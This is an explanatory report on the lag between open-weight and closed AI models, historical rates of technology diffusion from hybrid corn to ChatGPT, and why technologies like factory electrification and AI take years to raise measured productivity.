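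Epoch AI uses a different index and repeats the comparison for every day in a period. It found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months over the previous three years. Its rule favors open models, which count as having caught up unless the closed model is clearly better after allowing for errors in the scores. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year.

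The choice of tests affects the measured lag as much as the rule does. *How far behind are open models?* measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each score, such as 50% or 55%, on 17 tests. The lag was 4–6 months on tests with public questions and 8–10 months on tests with private ones. Developers of open models probably train on public questions, or on very similar ones, so the longer lag is probably more accurate. But private tests can also overstate the lag, because testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores.

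Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The 17-test study found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses only Artificial Analysis's main index, found that the gap peaked at nearly 10 months in December 2024 and then shrank to between 2 and 3.5 months. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a similar trend line and found that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not take this seriously, because the average over 18 tests had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's measure still showed a gap of three months.

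A lag of a few months can make a practical difference. Mozilla estimated that the best open models are 4.4 months behind the best closed ones, using data from the research group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete about half the time. At the rate closed models are improving, this means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can. If the closed model can do a job that takes a person twelve hours, the open model can do one that takes about seven.

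At g = 15, the formula predicts longer lags than those measured. A developer with a twentieth of the leader's budget, which is more than MiniMax or Z.ai had, should be about 13 months behind. Shortcuts such as distillation may explain the difference. But if software improves by 50× a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the formula gives 8 months without any shortcuts, about the lag measured in private tests. The data are too uncertain to tell these explanations apart.

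All of these measurements count the lag from the day a closed model goes on sale. If its developer had already been using it privately for three months, a measured lag of four months would actually be seven.

### What can lengthen the lag

Developers can slow followers by withholding weights. Meta's Llama models were open-weight, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through the company's own service. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its models but has also kept some of its stronger ones closed. Mozilla reports that a major US laboratory moved the other way, returning to open weights in the summer of 2026, and that Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. Followers can still distil a closed model if it is on sale, but not if it is unreleased.

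The leaders may also make discoveries that others can't copy quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's record of how well its models predict unseen text from its own code. A standard measure of their error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. If the cause is a new method that OpenAI keeps secret, followers could fall further behind. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and got the benefit of two years of ordinary research at once. Followers could probably repeat that more easily, given enough chips. Either way, estimates of g from before 2026 may be out of date.

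Companies that run closed models can also train on their users' corrections and complaints. A company that publishes weights for others to run doesn't see most of the use of its model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that training on live feedback will be the first technical area in which closed laboratories can clearly dominate.

Governments can lengthen the lag too. American limits on chip exports reduce what Chinese developers can do with a given budget, and in November 2026 the US government said it would tighten them. In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already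 public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licences for open-source exports. Exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

As drafted, the rules would probably do little to slow open-weight releases, but they would give the Chinese government a say over models that developers elsewhere depend on. If Beijing had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro and its close Chinese rivals within China, the best open-weight model available elsewhere on 3 December would have been Amazon's Ergo, and the lag on Raschka's measure would have been about six months instead of three.

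## How quickly earlier technologies spread

The best open-weight AI models trail the best closed ones by months, whereas countries have usually adopted new technologies decades apart, according to records that go back to the cotton-spinning machines of the 18th century. Economists measure a technology's spread by how widely it is used or by the total amount in use, and the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about whether poor countries are catching up.

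### The S-shaped curve

In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) studied how American farmers switched to hybrid seed, which breeders produce by inbreeding several lines of corn for years and then crossing them. Seed companies began selling good hybrids in the early 1930s in the Corn Belt, the farming region around Iowa. Farmers planted 6% of Iowa's corn acreage with hybrid seed in 1935 and 90% in 1940.

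In almost every state the share rose slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it neared its final level. Griliches fitted each state's figures with a logistic curve:

share = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is the year, K is the ceiling that the share approaches, b sets the speed, and a fixes the curve's position in time. The share grows at a rate of b × share × (K − share) / K, so growth depends on both how many have already switched and how many are left to switch. If K is 100% and b is 1, the share grows at 9 percentage points a year when it is 10%, 25 points when it is 50%, and 9 points again when it is 90%.

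Rearranging the formula gives ln(share / (K − share)) = a + bt, which is a straight line. At 10% of the ceiling the left side equals ln(1/9), or −2.197, and at 90% it equals ln(9), or 2.197. The line has to climb 4.39 between those points and it climbs by b each year, which gives

years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling = 4.39 / b

The last column of this table applies that formula to Griliches's estimates for four states.

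| State | Reached 10% of its ceiling | Ceiling (K) | b | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 100% | 1.02 | 4.3 |
| New York | 1939 | 95% | 0.36 | 12.2 |
| Texas | 1944 | 78% | 0.55 | 8.0 |
| Alabama | 1948 | 80% | 0.51 | 8.6 |

Hybrid corn reached 90% of its eventual level of use in Alabama about 16 and a half years after it did in Iowa. Only about four of those years came from farmers switching more slowly. The other twelve passed before Alabama's farmers began switching, because a hybrid bred for Iowa does badly in a different climate and each region needed its own. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, notes that good hybrids for the South appeared only in the middle of the 1940s, and warns against blaming southern farmers for the delay. Seed companies had gone first to the places where farmers grew the most corn and selling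 seed was most profitable.

Profit also explains much of the difference in how quickly farmers switched to hybrid corn once the seed was on sale. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, so the gain was worth more where harvests were larger. Farmers switched fastest where yields were high and farms grew many acres of corn.

An S-curve can fit adoption data well without showing why people switch when they do. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a working paper for the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), sorts the explanations into two groups. In the first, people's decisions depend on what others have done, for example because they learn from earlier users. In the second, firms differ in size, skills and costs, and each switches when the technology becomes worthwhile for it. Both can produce an S-curve. A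 demonstration project helps in the first case, but only a cheaper or better product helps in the second. Griliches treated the curve as a summary of the data, a little more refined than an average, and later called time in the curve "essentially exogenous", meaning that the share rises over time whatever happens to prices or quality.

The curve also forecasts poorly in the early years, when a forecast would be most useful. Suppose two technologies each start with 1% of their possible users and have a b of 0.7, but one will level off at 20% and the other at 100%. After two years they have reached 3.5% and 3.9%, a difference that most surveys would miss. After ten years they have reached 20% and 92%. Griliches could estimate ceilings because most states had nearly finished switching by the time he studied them.

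### Arrival and intensity

An S-curve that counts adopters shows how widely a technology is used but not how intensively. Even in Iowa, almost no farmer planted all of his corn land with hybrid seed when he first tried it. The curve leaves out more in the case of electricity, because use per person has no obvious ceiling. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) collected data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and found that the technologies no longer followed the logistic curve when the measure included intensity of use.

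Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, replaced the S-curve with one based on quantities that governments had recorded for a long time, such as tonnes of shipping, kilowatt-hours of electricity and numbers of telephones. In simplified form it is

m = h + income terms + gt + c × ln(t − v − D)

where m is the logarithm of the amount in use, t is the year and v is the year of invention. The income terms allow for the fact that richer countries buy more of most things. The numbers g and c describe the technology and are the same everywhere, but each country has its own h and its own D.

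D is the adoption lag, the years between the invention and the technology's arrival in the country. Adding ten years to D moves the curve ten years to the right without changing its shape. The level, h, moves the curve up or down, so a country with a low h uses less of the technology even after having it for a century.

Few countries recorded when a technology arrived, so Comin and Hobijn estimated the date from the shape of the country's usage curve. The logarithm in their formula grows by about 20% a year five years after arrival and by 2% a year after fifty, so a technology whose use is still climbing steeply and starting to level off probably came recently. In a 2008 draft of the same paper, they date the arrival of steam and motor merchant ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria, which is 25, 80, 113 and 171 years after an American patent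 of 1788. Each date is estimated from the growth of a whole fleet, so a country's first steamship may have sailed much earlier.

### Arrival times converged while use diverged

Comin and Hobijn found an average lag of 45 years between a technology's invention and its adoption, across 15 technologies and 166 countries. In the 2008 draft of their paper, where the average was 47 years, the lag shortened by 4.3 years for each decade later a technology was invented. This rate was almost the same before and after 1950, so the acceleration began long before computers. The trend can't continue in a straight line, because at that rate the 14-year lag for the personal computer, which they date to 1973, would fall to zero for inventions made around 2006.

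An average of 45 years is a weak guide to any single technology. Adoption lags in the draft had a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation, and differences between countries for 18%. A country's relative speed of adoption could also change. Japan took up steamships much later than most other rich countries, but took up 20th-century inventions faster than their average. Its income per person rose from 42% of the OECD average in 1870 to 126% in 1980. Comin and Hobijn estimate that differences in arrival times account for at least a quarter of the income differences between countries.

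*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) uses the level of the curve to measure how intensively each country used a technology after it arrived. It compares 17 "Western" countries, including Japan, with the rest of the world for 25 technologies. The average lag was 42 years, and the average country used a technology at 47% of the Western intensity. The next table uses the paper's fitted trends to show the typical result for inventions from three dates.

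| Invented in | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Intensity of use elsewhere (Western = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1980 | 11 years | 15 years | 25% |

The lag between a new technology's arrival in rich countries and in poor ones has shrunk from 42 years to about 4. But poor countries now use much less of new technologies, relative to rich countries, than they did of the technologies of 1820.

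Western incomes were 1.9 times those elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that the pattern of diffusion explains about three quarters of that widening, mainly through late arrival in the 19th century and shallow use in the 20th. They do not try to explain why use was shallow, but they mention possible causes, including interest groups that block a technology and a shortage of things it depends on, such as roads for cars. Their result relies on a growth model and on the assumption that the 25 technologies are typical of those invented in the period.

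### The 2026 update

Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries by adding solar power, wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. They found an average lag of 41 years and estimated that intensity of use in developing economies was 53% of the level in rich ones. The table gives some of their average lags and the number of countries used to calculate each.

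| Technology | Year they count from | Average lag in years | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles (cotton spinning) | 1779 | 117 | 25 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 49 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 73 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 60 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 35 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 63 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 21 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 43 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 32 |

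Most of the lags shorten steadily the later the technology was invented. Electricity's 49-year lag covers only its arrival in a country, and factories took longer still to reorganise around it. Solar power and electric cars are exceptions to the trend, so recent inventions don't always spread quickly. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) attributes the difference partly to infrastructure. A language model runs over the existing internet, while an electric car needs charging stations.

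Electric cars also resemble hybrid corn in Alabama, in that adoption waited for a usable product. The 21 countries in the sample then all started adopting them at about the same time. The adoption lag has a standard deviation of one year across these countries, compared with 22 years for petrol cars.

Rules can affect how quickly a technology spreads as much as equipment does. Developers of genetically modified crops take about 16.5 years on average to go from discovery to regulatory approval, according to WIPO. Once on sale, genetically modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80% of the cotton land in the United States but five in South Africa, partly because South Africa had simplified its approvals.

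### Jobs spread more slowly than products

A technology can spread across a whole country while the jobs involving it stay in a few cities. Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, tracked phrases for new technologies through American patents, job advertisements and companies' calls with investors. They found that 56% of the technologies with the most economic impact came from two places, Silicon Valley and the Northeast Corridor along the Atlantic coast. As a technology matured, employers elsewhere began to hire for it, but the jobs took around 50 years to disperse fully. Early jobs went mostly to highly skilled workers, and employers hired more people with fewer skills later, but the pioneering places kept much of the high-skilled work for decades.

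The 50-year figure is a projection. The Institute for New Economic Thinking gives the calculation behind it, which compares each technology's share of jobs across 917 urban areas. It measures unevenness with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of those shares divided by their average), which would be zero if every area had the same share. The coefficient fell by 18.5% in the first decade. If it kept falling by the same amount each decade, it would reach zero after about 54 years. If it instead fell each decade by 18.5% of what remained, more than a third would be left after 50 years.

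These findings come from a single country with one language, one currency and no internal borders. Work on a new technology probably takes longer to spread between countries than within one. Because the study measures employment, it is a better guide to who gets paid for a technology than to who benefits from using it.

### Weaknesses in the record

Each lag depends on its starting date, and Fink and colleagues start at different stages for different technologies. They date electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973, although electric cars were on the road in the 1890s, and solar power from a laboratory cell of 1954. But they date 2G, 3G and 4G from the first commercial service. The lag for electric cars therefore includes decades of engineering work, while the lag for 4G excludes the work done before launch. Some of the apparent acceleration comes from this difference. The internet's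 lag of 6 years starts in 1983, when its computers adopted a common set of rules for exchanging data. It would be 20 years if counted from the first links of its predecessor, ARPANET, in 1969.

Like Comin and Mestieri, Fink and colleagues chose technologies that rich and poor countries had both taken up widely. The average lag therefore shows how long successful technologies took to spread and leaves out failures such as supersonic passenger flight. A forecaster can't tell in advance whether a new technology will succeed.

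The data on recent technologies also cover too few years to capture the longest adoption lags. The data on 4G end in 2023, 14 years after its launch, so no measured lag for 4G can exceed 14 years, and the average leaves out any country that had no 4G network by then. Spindles had more than two centuries to spread, so their measured lags could be much longer.

The most encouraging result for poor countries rests on a doubtful measure. For inventions after 1990, Fink and colleagues find that the gap in intensity is closing, and that developing economies use 4G at 135% of the rich-country level. But these inventions are all mobile networks, and the figures count the people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. For ordinary mobile phones, which the same dataset measures by number of users, average intensity is only 43% of the rich-country level. Coverage of newer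 networks is also still uneven. According to WIPO, 12% of Africans had access to 5G in 2023, compared with 74% of Europeans.

Even the 53% for developing economies is probably too high. It is the average of all 1,275 of Fink and colleagues' estimates, 347 of which are for rich countries. When they estimate developing economies separately, they get 44%. Comin and Mestieri's 47% has the same problem.

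Only 57% of the estimates pass the checks used by Fink and colleagues, who reject an estimate if it puts a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention or is statistically too uncertain. For 2G, 23 of 110 countries pass. Comin and Hobijn, who kept about two thirds of their estimates, attribute the rejections to noisy records, upheavals such as civil war, and data that begin long after the technology arrived. They suspect that the missing estimates make poor countries' lags look shorter than they were, because these estimates are often for older technologies that spread slowly.

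Some estimates that pass also look wrong. For tractors, the median lag and the 99th percentile are both 69 years, so about half of the 86 countries appear to have adopted the tractor in 1961. Estimated adoption dates for fertiliser also cluster in that year. The most likely reason is that the records begin in 1961, so the estimates date the start of the records instead of the start of use.

There is little evidence on whether new technologies are still closing the gap in how soon they reach poor and rich countries. For technologies invented after 1990, the lag between invention and arrival shortened by 7.0% with each later year of invention in rich countries and by 5.4% in developing ones, which would mean that rich countries are pulling ahead again. But the rich-country figure comes from 12 observations, and its standard error of 3.5 points is more than twice the difference between the two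 rates. Fink and colleagues advise caution about that figure.

Their abstract also doesn't match their table. According to the abstract, lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The only inventions in the table from after 2000 are 3G, with an average lag of 7 years, and 4G, with an average lag of 2 years. Fifteen years is close to the lag for personal computers and mobile phones, both of which they date to 1973.

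Inconsistent starting dates and short records make recent technologies look faster than they were, while the tractor data may overstate the lag for an older one. The broad finding that lags have shortened is still fairly safe, because three sets of estimates agree on it and the drop from 117 years for spindles to 14 for personal computers is too large for such errors to explain. But neither 41 years nor 2 is a reliable forecast for AI.

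### ChatGPT in every country within days

According to WIPO, the telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world, while ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. A product can now spread almost immediately if it runs on phones, computers and networks that people already have. Waiting for suitable seed accounted for three quarters of Alabama's delay with hybrid corn, and chat assistants largely avoid a similar wait.

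Comparing ChatGPT's spread with the car's four decades exaggerates the acceleration, because the two figures measure different things. ChatGPT counts as having reached a country once it has a single visitor there. The figure for the car comes from the curve of total use, and the first car usually arrived long before the date that curve implies. The starting points also differ, since ChatGPT's spread is measured from its public release and the car's from Gottlieb Daimler's first petrol vehicle in 1885. Under the rule that Fink and colleagues apply to electric cars, ChatGPT's starting point would be no later than 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3.

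Early traffic figures are better evidence of spread than a count of countries. Fink and colleagues report that the United States produced more than 70% of the world's traffic to generative AI tools at launch, about 25% a month later and around 20% after that. By the middle of 2023, ChatGPT had roughly 500 million unique users a month, equal to 12.5% of the world's workforce. Even these figures give little idea of how deeply people used the tools.

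Earlier technologies left the largest gaps between countries in how intensively people used them. According to Fink and colleagues, the average country uses personal computers about half as intensively as rich countries do and cars about a quarter as intensively, although the car is nearly 140 years old. The internet reached the average country in 6 years, but is used there at only 44% of the rich-country intensity. A country whose people tried ChatGPT in the week it launched could still be using AI far less than the United States decades later.

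## Why a new technology takes years to raise output

A country can use a technology heavily for years and get little extra output from it. By 1919, electric motors supplied just over half of the power in American factories. Yet over about the previous three decades, the factories' output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital they used. Between 1919 and 1929, the rate was more than 5% a year. The economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s, and economists now apply the same reasoning to AI.

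### From one engine to many motors

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts ran from the shaft down to the machines. Each machine had to stand where a belt could reach it, so workers carried half-finished goods back and forth between machines. Repairs or changes in one department could stop the whole factory.

Most early buyers of electric motors kept this layout. In a system called group drive, a motor turned a shorter shaft, which still drove a cluster of machines by belt. This saved some fuel, but fuel was never a large cost. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites an estimate that energy made up 0.5% to 3% of production costs. Moving materials around cost far more, over a fifth of the average factory's wage bill.

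Engineers then gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Power now came through a wire, so managers could arrange machines in the order the work was done. They could put up lighter, single-storey buildings because the walls no longer had to carry shafts. They could also alter one department while the others kept running. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building after it electrified.

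Factory owners had good reasons to delay electrification. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, point out that it did not pay to scrap a steam-powered factory that still worked. Power from the grid became cheap only after 1914–1917, when large regional stations replaced the small generators that factories had run for themselves. Many firms built fully electric plants only in the 1920s, when conditions for investment were good.

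The spread of electric power followed a regular path. Historians usually put its share of factory power at about 5% in 1899, and Damron puts it below 10% in 1900. An S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, of the kind Griliches fitted to hybrid corn, reaches 81% in 1929 if it passes through 5% in 1899 and 50% in 1919. If it passes through 10% in 1900 instead, it reaches 76%. The actual share in 1929 was between the two, at nearly 80%. Both curves take 30 years or more to climb from 10% to 90%, compared with about four for hybrid corn in Iowa.

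Productivity hardly changed while the electric share rose from 5% to 50%, then surged as the share rose from 50% to 80%. Knowing exactly how fast motors were spreading would not have been enough to predict when the gains would come.

### The jump after 1919

Total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, rose by 76% in American manufacturing between 1919 and 1929, compared with 22% for the private economy as a whole and 14% for farming. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, so a single invention in one industry can't explain it. Factories also got more from their buildings and equipment. Capital per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 industry groups during the 1920s, after rising in all 17 between 1899 and 1909.

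Electricity was only part of the cause. More than a million Europeans a year moved to the United States in the decade before 1914, until the war and then new laws stopped this. After 1920 the hourly industrial wage, relative to prices, was 50% to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright argue that electrification and these changes in the labor market reinforced each other, because breakdowns in an electrified plant were costly, which made reliable workers more valuable. Damron cites estimates that electrification accounted for between a quarter and a half of manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

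### What happened inside North Carolina's factories

National totals can't show whether electricity made factories more productive or whether the best-run factories simply bought motors first. The individual census returns for these years no longer exist, so Damron used the reports that factories sent to North Carolina's labour department. One set covers 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926, and the other has about 15,700 yearly reports from factories in other industries between 1915 and 1926.

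Damron compared each cotton mill with itself before and after it electrified, allowing for changes that affected all mills in a given year. Output rose by about 14%, output per worker by 11% and total factor productivity by 9%. The highest wage a mill paid men rose by about 5% and the highest it paid women by about 3%, while the lowest wages did not detectably change. Electricity therefore raised the return to skill. Damron suggests it replaced unskilled work such as carrying materials.

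The mills also used more power and more spindles per worker, but these explain little of the gain. Electrified mills did not run more night shifts, and their cloth was not clearly better. Damron concludes by elimination that reorganisation was responsible, since the reports do not describe the layout of any mill. Another comparison supports this conclusion. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water produced only about 1% more, which could be chance.

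In the other industries, the size of the effect depends heavily on which factories Damron compared. The labour share is the part of the value of a factory's output that it pays to its workers.

| Comparison | Output per worker | Average wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrified and other factories in the same industry and year | +72% | +48% | −3.7 points |
| The same, allowing for capital, power, size and share of women | +48% | +30% | −2.5 points |
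| The same factories over time | +25% | +17% | −1.7 points (could be zero) |

Damron's text gives 30% and 16% for the first row, but the coefficients in the paper's table are logarithms and convert to 72% and 48%. The gap shrinks as the comparison gets fairer, which suggests much of it reflects the kind of factory that electrified. Damron offers another reason: an old factory can't get the full benefit without a new building or a thorough redesign. Both explanations are probably true, but the data can't separate them. In every row output per worker rose more than wages did, which is why the labour share fell.

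Access to power and money also affected which factories electrified. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 kilometres away. Corporations were much more likely to use it than individual owners, mainly because corporations had more capital and were in industries that suited electricity. Cotton mills that opened after 1915 overwhelmingly chose electricity from the start. Of the 19 that didn't, three had bought existing factories and five were in towns with no other electrified mill.

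This gave a region that industrialised late an advantage. In 1929, purchased electricity supplied 77% of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills and 41% in those of Massachusetts, where the industry was older.

The gain Damron measured in each mill is too small to explain the national surge. If every American factory had become 9% more productive on switching to electricity, the rise in the electric share from 50% to 80% would have added less than 3% to manufacturing productivity, which actually grew by 76%. The rest must have come from newly built plants, from reorganisation that continued long after the motors arrived, or from causes other than electricity. Cotton mills may also have had less to gain than other factories.

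### The computer paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour had grown by only about 1.5% a year since the mid-1970s, while firms spent heavily on computers. David (1989) replied in *Computer And Dynamo* that people in 1900 could have said the same of the dynamo, the electric generator.

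Growth in output per hour then rose to nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, before falling to less than half that. David and Wright were writing in the middle of the upswing and saw signs of a longer period of fast growth. Computers did eventually raise productivity, as they expected, but the surge lasted about a decade, whereas the era of fast growth that they say began in the 1920s continued into the 1970s.

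### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson gave a more exact account of the delay, which they called the productivity J-curve. A new technology needs complementary investment in skills, reorganisation, equipment and data. Official statistics count new machines and software as investment, but mostly leave out the time staff spend redesigning procedures or learning a new system.

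Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. For two years, 10 of them reorganise the firm's work instead, and the new methods then let everyone make 20% more.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers reorganising | Goods made | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 120 | 1.20 |

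Measured productivity falls by 10% in year 1, although nobody is working less effectively. If the 10 workers had built a machine worth 10 units, statisticians would have added it to the firm's output, and productivity would have stayed at 1.00. The new methods are also an asset, but statisticians don't record them. In year 3 measured productivity jumps by 33%, which overstates the true 20% improvement. The figures dip and then rise above their starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

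The hidden investment has to be large to noticeably lower measured productivity. If the firm had moved only one worker, the dip would have been 1%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in sales.

### Bottlenecks

Even a firm that has finished reorganising may gain little if the technology speeds up only part of its work. Suppose an analyst needs ten hours for a report, five to write it and five to interview people and check facts. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the report takes 5.5 hours and the analyst works 1.82 times as fast as before. In general, if AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k, total speed rises by a factor of

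1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The next table applies it to tasks with different shares of work that AI can speed up.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 2 times faster | AI is 10 times faster | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

If AI already does half the work ten times faster, making that half instant adds little. A better model helps much more if it can take on work that people had to do, for example if the analyst can trust it to check the facts. The formula treats the share of work that AI speeds up as fixed, so whether AI can remove its own bottlenecks is a separate question.

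AI can also create new work. If the analyst has to spend two extra hours checking the AI's draft, the report takes 7.5 hours and the gain falls to 1.33. With 4.5 extra hours, the gain disappears. EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026) describes a June 2026 European Central Bank survey of euro-area workers, in which 56% of those who used AI at work said they completed more. Among users whose output had not risen, the most common explanation was the extra time they spent on review.

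Scientific research can run into the same limit. If AI lets scientists come up with hypotheses faster than they can test them, the pace of discovery depends on how quickly laboratories can run experiments. AI would still help if it led scientists to test better ideas.

Forecasts for whole economies use the same arithmetic. When AI affects only a small part of the work, the total gain is roughly that part multiplied by the average saving, so cutting the cost of 5% of an economy's work by 14% raises productivity by about 0.7%. The economist Daron Acemoglu forecast a similar gain of at most 0.66% in American total factor productivity over ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares this with a much larger forecast by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula. The two forecasts differ mostly in their assumptions about how much work AI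 will affect and how much it will save, which nobody can yet observe for the economy as a whole.

### What AI has done for firms' output so far

Trials of single tasks often show large gains, such as the 15% average improvement in customer support. Surveys of whole firms find much smaller ones. The broadest, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), questioned nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Most of its surveys are run with central banks, which helps to recruit real executives. Past answers from the American and British panels also closely track official figures for output and employment.

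About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not changed sales per employee over the previous three years. Yotzov and colleagues estimated an average gain of 0.29% over that period, counting a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. The executives expected AI to add 1.4% over the next three years.

The estimate is rough. The lowest gain an executive could choose covered anything up to 5%, and one who suspected a gain of half a percent may well have answered "no impact". But the executives also used AI for only about 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI let them do three hours' work in that time, it would save less than 4% of a 40-hour week, and the firm gains only if they use the saved time to produce more.

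Orrell (2026), in *The Daily Scrape*, summarises an October 2026 revision of the paper, in which 78% of firms use AI. Executives now think AI has added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the past three years, or about 0.6% in total, and they expect it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three. The reported gain has roughly doubled since the earlier version, though some of the change may come from differences in the sample or the questions.

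National statistics show no clear effect from AI yet. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve attribute most of the increase to causes that predate generative AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026). They did most of their analysis in June 2026 and think AI will probably have large and lasting effects eventually. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared the seven largest technology companies with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 index of large American firms. According to Orrell, Slok found that revenue per worker and profit margins had risen among the seven and stayed flat among the rest. That fits a market in which the sellers of AI gain before its users do, but the seven also earn money from advertising, phones and other products.

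Yotzov and colleagues cite Danish research by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that by 2024 chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment, for either individual workers or whole workplaces. They also cite American payroll data in which jobs for 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other jobs. A firm can therefore change whom it hires before its output visibly changes.

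Managers' opinions may be a poor guide to whether AI is raising productivity. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) notes that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors. But in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Mark Ma reports that managers' optimism about AI has no measurable link to productivity.

There are signs that AI, like electricity, pays off more when firms use it throughout their work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that American firms which had integrated AI more broadly tended to perform better, although workers mostly used it for three or fewer tasks. This comparison has the same weakness as the first row of Damron's table, since well-run firms may adopt AI more thoroughly and would have done better anyway. Comparing the same North Carolina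 factories over time cut the apparent gain in output per worker from 72% to 25%.

Two careful studies can also reach different conclusions because they use different data. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that some measures of AI track its invention and others track its use, and that some capture what firms do and others what investors believe.

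### How to test the J-curve

Supporters of the J-curve can use it to explain any absence of results. If productivity is flat, they can say that firms are still investing, and they can say the same next year, even about a technology that will never pay off. The precedent of electricity makes this problem worse, because electricity took about three decades to raise productivity, so an equally long wait for AI can seem reasonable.

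Researchers can test this theory, because if hidden investment is holding measured productivity down, firms must be making that investment now. The evidence so far suggests that most are not making much of it. A column published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, describes a survey in which AI spending per employee was low. Most of the money, 65% in smaller firms and 54% in those with more than 500 employees, went to purchases such as subscriptions and services. A firm that buys a chat subscription and changes nothing else, like a factory that attached a motor to its old shaft, is not making the hidden investment the theory describes.

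The survey by Yotzov and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much productivity the J-curve could be hiding. According to Orrell, some of the American executives surveyed expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI in 2026. An American worker produces somewhat under $200,000 of output a year, so even if all of that spending went on building unrecorded assets, it would lower measured productivity by only about 1%. The time staff spend learning and reorganising would add to this. Few surveys measure that time, but they could do so at little cost by asking firms how many hours they devote to such work.

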